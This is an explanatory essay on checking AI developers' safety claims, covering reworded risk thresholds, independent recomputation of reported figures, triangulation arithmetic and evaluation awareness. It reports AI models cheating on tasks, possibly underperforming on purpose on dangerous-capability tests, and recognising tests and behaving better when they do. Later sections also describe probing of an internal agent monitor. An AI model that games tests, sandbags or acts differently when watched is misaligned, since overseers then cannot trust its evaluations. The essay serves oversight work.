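In April 2025, OpenAI made a different kind of change by removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The framework had previously rated models on persuasion, weapons, hacking and autonomy. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" overall solely because of persuasion, since the model scored "low" in every other category. By April 2025 newer models had reached "medium" in other categories, so removing persuasion did not lower their overall rating. But a later rise in persuasive ability would no longer change any rating in the framework. After Anthropic's rewordings, readers can still assess the row under the old wording, but they can restate a discontinued category only if someone keeps running the tests.

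### Correction or convenience

Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) expects that if a developer's model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because people hurrying towards a release will find reasons not to count it, and a threshold they can always revise at that point doesn't constrain them.

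The objection is especially strong against Anthropic because, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, its original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the February rewrite, an Anthropic insider replies that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that many people thought it was binding.

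Developers also have a good case for improving early thresholds, which they wrote before anyone knew how the capabilities would develop. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself and operate autonomously as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the capability, at the level it had first considered, didn't require them. It also admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz accepts part of this argument, reasoning that if companies could never relax a rule, they couldn't risk writing a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes when an event is pending, and he wants companies to bear some real burden before they change anything.

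Records of problems with the old definition from before the pressure began are good evidence that the change is a correction. If engineers complained about the definition a year before any model came close to meeting it, they can't have been responding to the near miss. Publishing the result under the old definition also counts in a company's favour, because it gives up the main benefit of a convenient change. So does keeping the old safeguards in place while the new definition is under discussion. An overseer should be more suspicious if the explanation is vague, or if the change spares the company a duty it was about to incur.

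By these standards, Anthropic's April edit looks mostly like a correction, since the February wording was ambiguous, as readers had pointed out. The July edit is harder to judge. Anthropic explained it clearly, and Mowshowitz considers the new wording fine, if harder to parse. But it took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, and METR thinks the models at that date may already have crossed the threshold. The November determination is evidence against the idea that Anthropic would keep moving the threshold to avoid meeting it, because the company applied the stricter wording to itself. It doesn't show whether the April wording would have led to the same result earlier. The weapons revision has the weakest public explanation, a single phrase, though Anthropic's disclosure about uplift lets readers see why the wording matters.

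Small edits deserve the same treatment. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its stronger security standard had to cover. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. Later that month, it released its first model under the standard. The argument may be sound, but a board member should have asked whether the company could have met the standard without the new exclusion.

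That question is best raised with the board, because it approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of implementing the policy, both propose the changes and decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Directors could refuse to consider any new wording until they have seen how the current models fare under both the old and the new version.

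### What a stable definition can hide

Checking definitions takes the least effort of the five techniques when the documents are public. Zinner needed only three versions of a prospectus, and a regulator could compare every major developer's safety framework in a few days. The results may also matter legally, since GovAI notes that these frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Internal metrics are harder to check because outsiders can't see their definitions, but a board can require that every change appear beside the figure it affects.

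The technique works best when a team has dropped part of what a metric covered. It can also expose a false report if the records show that someone changed the definition to avoid a red status. It doesn't help when a metric was wrong from the start. The 99% refusal rate from leaked test questions could keep the same formula, population and limit for years, so a reviewer would find no change.

People can also interpret a definition differently even when its wording stays the same. Two teams at Anthropic could apply "very low" to quite different risks under the same policy wording. A definition can also go out of date while everyone applies it consistently. If users of the invented filter start speaking their requests, a metric that covers only chat and uploaded files will miss a growing share of the traffic. A reviewer who finds that a definition hasn't changed for a year should therefore ask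 which products, users and models have arrived since it was written.

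## Recomputing the number independently

A metric can keep the same definition for years and be wrong the whole time, like the 99% refusal rate that came from leaked test questions. Independent recomputation gives the overseer a second number that should match the reported one, and someone has to explain any difference.

### Three depths of recomputation

Suppose a safety team reports that its model refused 99% of 4,000 dangerous requests last month. The quickest check is to redo the arithmetic from the team's inputs. If the team's table lists 3,920 refusals, the rate is 98%, so someone made a mistake or rounded generously. This check catches wrong formulas, miscounts and summaries that don't match the figures they summarize. JPMorgan's reviewers could have found the spreadsheet error this way, and METR found a miscounted answer in Anthropic's staff survey by comparing the summary with the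 responses.

A checker can also recompute the figure from the raw records, here the 4,000 transcripts. Suppose the team's software counted every answer that opened with an apology as a refusal, but 200 of those answers went on to give the dangerous information. The checker would count only 3,720 refusals, or 93%. But if the model had already seen the questions in training, the transcripts would contain genuine refusals, and the recomputed figure would be as misleading as the original.

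To catch that fault, the checker has to measure again with a separate test, such as new questions that the model can't have seen. If the model refuses only 70% of the new questions, and they are no harder than the old ones, the original test was faulty. Measuring again usually takes the most effort, because the checker needs access to the model and a more trustworthy test than the original.

| Depth | What the checker needs | Wrong greens it can catch | What it can miss |
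|---|---|---|---|
| Redoing the arithmetic | The reported inputs | Slips, and summaries that don't fit their own figures | Anything wrong with the inputs |
| Rebuilding from raw records | Records that the reporting team did not select or edit | False reports, and gaps in scope if the records go beyond the team's own | Faulty measures, and events that nobody recorded |
| Measuring again | Access to the thing itself and a separate instrument | Faulty measures and false reports | Whatever the new instrument doesn't cover |

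### Waiting times at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to military veterans. In 2014 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, investigated waiting times at the VA health system in Phoenix, Arizona. The VA recommended that new patients get their first primary care appointment within 14 days. According to Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014), waiting times affected staff bonuses and pay rises, and superiors pressed schedulers to alter the times.

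For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), an interim report, investigators drew a statistical sample of 226 new patients' appointments from the 2013 financial year. They worked out each wait again and compared the results with the figures that Phoenix had reported to the national database. Phoenix New Times' *Phoenix VA Investigation* quotes the results:

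| | Reported by Phoenix | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share waiting more than 14 days | 43% | About 84% |

Both columns describe the same 226 veterans, so sampling error can't explain the difference between them. It matters only when extending the result to other patients, and even then the margin of error on 84% is only about 5 percentage points either way.

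The inspector general believed that most of the missing time fell between the day a veteran asked for an appointment and the day staff entered one in the system. Suppose a veteran asked on 1 March, and on 31 May a scheduler booked an appointment for 24 June. The veteran waited 115 days, but counting from the booking date would give only 24. Recalculating waits from booking dates would have repeated the error, so the investigators had to count from an earlier event.

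The appointment records also left out everyone who had no appointment, so even a careful check of the 226 appointments could not have revealed them. Associated Press (2014) reported that about 1,400 veterans were on the electronic waiting list and another 1,700 were waiting without being on it, which means the official list omitted more than half of the people waiting.

About a quarter of the patients in the sample received some care while they waited, so the recomputed average of 115 days overstates how long patients went without care. This affects how much harm the delays did, but not whether the reported figure was wrong.

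### Automated air monitors in China

Nobody can recompute a figure if the people who took the reading never recorded the true value. China's central government had this problem with air pollution because it relied on readings from local officials, who had reason to want low numbers. When it automated the monitoring, cities switched over on different days, which let researchers measure how much the reported figures changed.

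Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. They used regression discontinuity, which here means comparing readings from just before and just after the day a city switched to a new monitor. Weather and traffic affect pollution, but there is no reason for them to change it abruptly on that day. Because the switch dates differed, a single national event can't explain the pattern either. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

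The rise was widespread but uneven. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities, and 33 of them were also statistically significant. The average increase was 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those that were more polluted before the switch.

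A jump in the readings could mean that officials had cheated, or that the new machine reads higher than the old one. If the change of machine were the whole explanation, we would expect a similar proportional rise everywhere. The gaps were larger in heavily polluted cities, where an honest reading would have been most embarrassing, and this fits manipulation better. For any one city, though, the jump can't show whether an official was dishonest or a device was badly calibrated.

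After the switch, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, which suggests that the false readings had led residents to protect themselves less.

An AI developer could copy the method on a small scale. Suppose a manager compiles the weekly count of monitoring failures by hand, and the board arranges for the logs to go straight to internal audit from 1 June. If the count has averaged 10 a week and is 14 in each of the next eight weeks, the manager's compilation was probably missing some failures. The board should keep the date of the switch quiet so that nobody can raise the manual count gradually to hide the jump. It also needs to know who maintains the logging, because that person could still bias the count, just as a local official can lower the readings from an automated air pollution monitor by placing it in a park.

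### The European review of banks' risk models

The European Central Bank (ECB) has used its legal powers to check figures across an industry. Large banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates help determine how much capital they need. If a bank lends €100 million and its model gives the loan a risk weight of 50%, the loan adds €50 million to the bank's risk-weighted assets. A lower risk weight makes the bank look better capitalised without adding any capital.

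By the mid-2010s supervisors doubted that banks' models were consistent with one another or with the rules. From 2016 to 2021 the ECB ran its Targeted Review of Internal Models, which covered credit risk, market risk and the risk that trading partners default. Inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They examined the data and methods behind the models, using the same techniques throughout so that they could compare banks.

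The ECB reported the results in April 2021. Its inspectors had made more than 5,800 findings, and the review had raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% of the total for the models it covered. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €80 billion of risk-weighted assets, for example, has a capital ratio of 12.5%. If all those assets were calculated with models in the review and rose by 12%, to €89.6 billion, the ratio would fall to 11.2%. The bank would have lost no money, but it would have less room before it had to raise capital or cut its lending.

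Some of the 12% increase came from real weaknesses in data and modelling, and some from the ECB applying the rules more strictly or more uniformly than national supervisors had, so it doesn't measure dishonesty. Most banks could keep using their models, often with an add-on until they had fixed the problems. The inspectors worked mostly from the banks' own records and didn't build a separate model of every loan book, so the review was closer to rebuilding the figures than to measuring the risk again.

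A regulator of AI developers could borrow two features of this design. The ECB applied one method to every bank, so a bank couldn't blame a bad result on unusually harsh inspectors. A bad finding also changed the number the bank had to use. But the review took about five years, which is much longer than an AI developer keeps a model in service.

### The figure of 1.97 in Anthropic's August report

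Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress requires a doubling.

METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain than in the public one. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator was 1.97 times the earlier pace. It thought the public report would have been more informative if it had put the acceleration at about two rather than below two.

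An acceleration figure is the ratio of the current rate of improvement to the earlier one. If an indicator used to improve by 10 points a year and now improves by 19.7, the acceleration is 19.7 ÷ 10, or 1.97. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe it accurately. But a director who reads only "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3 or 1.6 and conclude that the company has plenty of time before it reaches the threshold.

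The wording also leaves out the uncertainty. Suppose that errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. If 1.97 is the best guess, the true value has about a 46% chance of being above 2, so a board deciding whether the company had crossed an important line would have evidence only slightly better than a coin toss. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet".

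In Anthropic's defence, its best guess was below two, and one indicator doesn't establish how fast research as a whole is moving. The public report also gave attentive readers some warning. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a section showing that the models' capabilities had grown faster than a straight line, although not fast enough to meet the policy's definition of a doubling. But Anthropic was wrong to present a close, uncertain call as if it were settled.

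METR could think it plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold and still agree that their catastrophic risk was low, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Its correction didn't overturn the risk rating but showed that the company might have less time to prepare for the next one.

Calculating 1.97 took little more than a division, but it required private figures. Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's other arithmetic. After a staff survey suggested that a Mythos model had made employees about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress through higher staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this estimate if the uplift meant people working that much faster.

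Redwood's rough formula implies that if people worked 40 times as fast, research on algorithms would go 40^0.55, or about 7.6, times as fast. Overall progress would then be two-thirds of 7.6 plus one-third, or about 5.4 times the old rate, which is far more than double. Getting Anthropic's answer from the same formula would require an exponent of about 0.25. So the dispute is probably about how much faster staff can speed up research when computing power is limited. An overseer could ask Anthropic which exponent it assumed and why.

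### METR's own estimate in October

METR then made its own estimate during its team's eleven weeks at Anthropic. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so that it could place them on the same timeline as public ones. It then compared how steeply the scores had risen before and after October 2025. In the main analysis they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, which amounts to nearly two years of earlier progress in one. The result depended a good deal on the method:

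| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

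A one-time jump in scores can also look like a faster pace. Suppose an index usually rises 15 points a year, and a much larger model adds a one-off 6 points. The index rises 21 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount, even though the underlying pace is the same. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have explained Mythos this way. The scores of the newer unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend, and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

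In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user tested a middle position by having an AI model redraw METR's published chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also matched the data quite well. The user needed only the points on the chart, which is a good reason to publish them even when a company won't publish the underlying evidence.

The ratio also depends on which earlier period is used for comparison. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and noted that Anthropic may have been unusually slow for part of that time, which would inflate the ratio. But the research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration across several measures of AI capability that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If progress in Anthropic's models had already sped up by then, a comparison with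 an earlier period would give a higher ratio.

METR's estimate of AI's share is less certain still. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. This was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

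AI's share of the speedup can affect whether a company has met a threshold. Suppose progress has doubled from 10 points a year to 20, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 10. Without AI, progress would have been 12 points a year, so AI has made it about 1.7 times as fast. The company would then fall short of the part of its threshold that requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. But if progress would otherwise have slowed to 10 points a year or less, because good ideas were getting harder to find, the company would meet that part. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, read the published report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

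Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR based its estimate on scores that Anthropic had recorded, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models to test them itself. It could choose its own method for estimating the trend, but if some benchmark questions had leaked into the training data, its result would contain the same error as Anthropic's scores. The scores also concern well-specified tasks, whose answers a computer or a person can readily grade. Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that qualification from its summary line, which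 stated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

One reason to take the estimate seriously anyway is that METR's team is unlikely to have chosen its assumptions to produce a doubling. Mowshowitz observes that the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

### Testing released models from outside

Anyone with an account can measure a released model again. Gray Swan, a security startup, does this with models from several developers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it opened to the public in December 2026, includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. A director could compare the results with the company's own reports. Suppose managers report that cheating is rare in the company's models, but an outside test finds it in 5% of one model's runs and 40% of another's. The director could then ask which model the managers meant.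 If the test uses the same scenarios for every model, its ranking is probably more reliable than its percentages, because customers may give their agents very different work.

The tracker can't cover everything a board needs to know. It doesn't test models that a developer keeps for internal use, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. It also can't show whether the developer's monitors run on every cluster or whether its classifiers cover contractors. A tester with an ordinary account would have found Anthropic's biological classifiers working throughout the eleven months when they were off on the contractor platforms. Once a test is public, developers can train their models to do well on it, so Gray Swan will have to keep writing new scenarios.

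Measurement is getting harder even for specialists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's own tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They find that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

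A model can also spoil a measurement by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or by cheating and appearing more capable than it is. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also drew reassurance from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, but that part of the check was not independent because OpenAI was answering about its own model.

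Outsiders can measure unreleased models if developers let them in. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR was able to test four developers' internal models and read the models' reasoning. Testers can examine safeguards in the same way. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI probing the system that monitors its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version that existed up to 21 July. OpenAI replied that it had patched the ones affecting its live systems. METR has not verified this, so OpenAI's claim is itself a green status that someone could test by repeating the attacks.

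### Choosing which numbers to recompute

Recomputing is the most decisive technique when the claim is a number. TSB's directors could dispute what a sensible question would have been, and Anthropic can argue about why it reworded a threshold. A recomputed figure of 115 days is much harder to dispute when the report gave 24 for the same patients. But many of AI developers' most important claims aren't numbers, and nobody can recompute "very low" until the company explains what probability or amount of harm it means.

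Recomputation can also support a green rating that the reporting team justified poorly. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating for automated research, but its own tests helped persuade it to agree. A board that had only criticized the survey might have wrongly concluded that the risk was high.

The work increases quickly with depth, so a board should match the depth to the decision. An internal auditor can redo the arithmetic for every figure in a board paper in a day or two. Rebuilding takes longer, but as in Phoenix, a couple of hundred randomly chosen cases can be enough when the error is large. Detecting a small error takes a bigger sample. If a filter's reported miss rate is 1% and the true rate is 2%, 200 cases would contain about four misses instead of two, a difference that could easily be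 due to chance.

New measurements are most useful when a wrong number would change a decision, especially if the reported figure is just on the safe side of a limit. The board and the checker should agree beforehand how large a difference will count as a disagreement, because afterwards both sides will know which answer suits them. For a threshold like Anthropic's, the board should also ask for the estimate and its range instead of a statement that the company is above or below the threshold. The August report could have given the figure as "1.97, and plausibly above 2."

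## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

A recomputed figure that matches the reported one should reassure a board only if the two could have come out differently. If the checker reuses the leaked test questions, both figures will be 99% however dangerous the model is. Triangulation avoids this by comparing sources whose errors have different causes.

### Similar methods and different methods

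The standard account comes from a psychology paper, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which distinguishes reliability from validity. A measure is reliable if very similar methods give the same result, and valid to the extent that very different methods do. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable, but its owner could use it a hundred times without discovering the error.

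One of their examples used data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits, each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, but the two measures of honesty had a correlation of only 0.12. The ratings agreed mainly because they came from the same classmates, who may have been reporting a general impression of each child. Three green lines on a dashboard can agree for the same reason if one optimistic manager filled in all three.

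In another study, officers and their subordinates both rated the officers on 11 aspects of leadership. The two groups' ratings of the same aspect agreed better than their ratings of different aspects for only one of the 11, and its correlation was just 0.29. An overseer who hears only from managers, or only from their staff, could get a very incomplete picture.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted measures of different things to give different results. If a review process has rated every project green for three years, the board learns very little from its latest green rating, because the process might have rated a failing project green too.

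The sociologist Norman Denzin later broadened triangulation to cover different data, investigators and theories as well as different methods. These types protect against different errors. Two auditors who read the same log can correct each other's misreadings, but neither will notice an event missing from the log.

### What has to be true before agreement counts

Agreement between sources is evidence only when they address the same claim, and similar-sounding claims are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the safety documentation it published with the model in September, rated the risk from automated research as low and described METR's outside testing as consistent with that rating. A director who concluded that both sources agreed no model had crossed the early-warning threshold would have read too much into this, because METR later thought that July's models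 might have crossed it.

The sources' errors must also have different causes. An overseer can check this by tracing each source back to its original record. The engineer's note, the manager's summary and the director's green rating count as one source if the summary and rating are based on the note. Similarly, an outside review depends on the company's account if it draws only on the company's own report, as the review by Jurkovic and colleagues did.

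Campbell and Fiske call independence "a matter of degree", and an auditor can estimate the degree by planting faults. Suppose the auditor plants 50 and each of two checks misses 20 of them, or 40%. If the misses are unrelated, both checks should miss about 0.4 × 0.4 × 50, or 8, of the same faults. If they miss the same 18, they share a blind spot, and the auditor can look for what those 18 faults have in common.

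Finally, someone has to investigate disagreements instead of averaging them away. The reason is clearer with numbers.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a board has 1,000 green lines and 20% of them hide a red. A check catches 60% of the hidden reds and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound lines. Of the 200 hidden reds, the check misses 80. Of the 800 sound lines, it clears 720. The chance that a cleared line hides a red is therefore

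80 ÷ (80 + 720) = 10%

One clean result has halved the risk. Suppose the board then orders a second check that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It misses 32 of the remaining 80 hidden reds (40%) and clears 648 of the 720 sound lines (90%). The chance of a hidden red after two clean results is therefore 32 ÷ 680, or 4.7%.

If the second check repeats the first one's results, the figure stays at 10%. The board has paid for a check that adds no information, yet it will probably feel safer. Partial overlap gives a figure in between. If neither check can detect half of the 80 missed reds, and the second check catches 60% of the rest, 56 remain hidden and the chance is 56 ÷ 704, or 8%. Further checks of the same kind would never find the 40 that none of them can detect.

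With two independent checks, the 1,000 lines divide as follows:

| Results | Hidden reds | Sound lines | Chance of a hidden red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 32 | 648 | 4.7% |
| One clean, one alarm | 96 | 144 | 40% |
| Both alarms | 72 | 8 | 90% |

A board that treats one clean result and one alarm as cancelling out would keep its original 20% estimate of the chance of a hidden red, when the chance is really 40%. The 240 lines with mixed results contain almost half of all the hidden reds, so they are worth investigating even though most will turn out to be sound.

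A real board won't know what share of faults its checks catch (60% in this example), and planting faults gives only a rough estimate. But it can usually judge whether two checks start from the same records, and here whether they do makes the difference between 4.7% and 10%.

### Samples with no failures

Checkers often find no failures in a sample. If the sample contains *n* random cases, they can use the "rule of three" to estimate, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

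The rule comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which a sample would still have a 5% chance of being clean. The chance that all *n* cases are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean cases, the failure rate is probably below 1%. After 30, it could still be nearly 10%. As in the Basel test for banks, a bad system can still produce a clean result when the sample is small.

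The rule of three applies only to the population the checker sampled. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a filter scores 10 million of the 13 million exchanges a company's models handle each week. An auditor samples 3,000 exchanges from the filter's log and finds that every one has a score. If the auditor applies the rule to all exchanges, they will conclude that fewer than 0.1% lack a score. The actual share is 23%, but those exchanges aren't in the log, so the auditor would miss them even by checking all 10 million entries.

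If the auditor instead drew exchanges from a complete list of the models' answers, 12 would probably be enough to include at least one that the filter had not scored. The chance that the filter had scored all 12 is (10/13)^12, or about 4%.

Anthropic's first search for test runs that had reached the internet missed the fourth incident for this reason. The incident was not in the roughly 141,000 transcripts the company scanned, so reading them more carefully would not have uncovered it. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an AI agent to do the searching.

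### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests of AI models can share a fault because the model may recognise them as tests and behave differently. Suppose a developer runs five tests, each with a 40% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4^5, or about 1%. But if the same artificial style lets the model recognise all five tests and hide the tendency, that chance could be as high as 40%.

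Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a conversation was meant to complete a practical task or to measure performance. They calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% to 89%. The newest model tested from each of the three companies did better than its predecessors.

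These figures measure how well models can spot a test when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The measurement also had shared faults. The researchers found that questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, and that the model that had written a transcript affected how test-like it seemed to every judge.

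Recognizing a test can bias a model's results in either direction. The model might behave well because it treats the task as graded, or recklessly because it treats the task as a simulation with no real consequences. A board therefore can't correct for this bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

#### How common it is

Developers' figures for how often models recognize a test depend on how they measure it. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, Anthropic also looked at the internal activity of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found signs of awareness in about 29% of test transcripts. The two methods count different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean the newer model was less aware.

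In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". The problem seems to have grown since. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a November finding that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from automated audits scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made.

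cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of what this awareness does to the model's behaviour. That is a serious omission for anyone relying on the audits. If the choices were trivial, such as adding a remark that the scenario looked artificial, 43% might hardly matter. If the model refused to sabotage something because it suspected a test, even 5% would be alarming.

A single percentage can also combine different kinds of evaluation awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A developer could therefore halve the overall rate of awareness without reducing the kind that makes a model look safer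 than it is.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say a conversation is a test, saying so has little effect on their behaviour. It also describes evaluation awareness as "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument" and mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Declining was reasonable because another clean result would have looked like independent confirmation when it wasn't.

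### Evidence that goes wrong for other reasons

A developer can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. This gives only a minimum for how often the model recognises a test, because the model may not write it down. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without written reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, although their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of being tested.

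Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on this activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. This evidence doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but the detectors may be responding to some other difference between the prompts, such as formal wording. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models unless the developer gives them access.

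Developers can also suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and repeat the test. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse, so some of its good behaviour in the original tests probably depended on recognising them. Suppression had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did in ordinary tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*.

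That is fairly reassuring if the suppression worked, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. The study used a model with a marker in its output that tracked its awareness, so the researchers could check suppression methods against a known answer, much as an auditor plants faults. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation brought the marker close to zero, but altering its internal activity worked less well. If the same is true of larger models, a developer may think it has removed awareness when some remains.

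The summary of the Mythos Preview findings suggests relying more on the 71% of transcripts without internal signs of awareness. This is sensible up to a point, but those transcripts aren't a random sample. If scenarios about serious sabotage are the easiest to recognise, the remaining 71% will mostly involve milder behaviour, and good conduct in them won't show that the model behaves well when serious sabotage is possible.

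Errors in records of real use differ most clearly from those in other sources, because the model has no test to recognise. But serious misbehaviour may be rare, monitoring may cover little of the traffic, and users may not notice or report problems. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a compromise in which a developer removes the last answer from a real conversation and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that conversations altered in this way still carried traces of the original model, even after they had replaced up to nine messages, so the method doesn't quite reproduce real use.

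For a claim such as "this model doesn't deceive its users", a board would learn more from one set of tests, one interpretability study and one review of real conversations than from ten sets of tests. If the tests find no deception but the interpretability study shows that the model was thinking about being graded, the board should ask for the results of only those tests in which the model wasn't thinking about being graded.

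### Tests that every model passes

Saturated tests can agree simply because none of them has room to show a large improvement. Suppose three tests of research ability each have 100 questions, and last year's model answered 98 correctly on every test. This year's model answers 99. All three scores rose by only one point, but they would have risen about as much if the new model had been twice as capable, so their agreement is almost no evidence that progress is slow.

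Kinniment and colleagues responded to this problem when they updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that depended on judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

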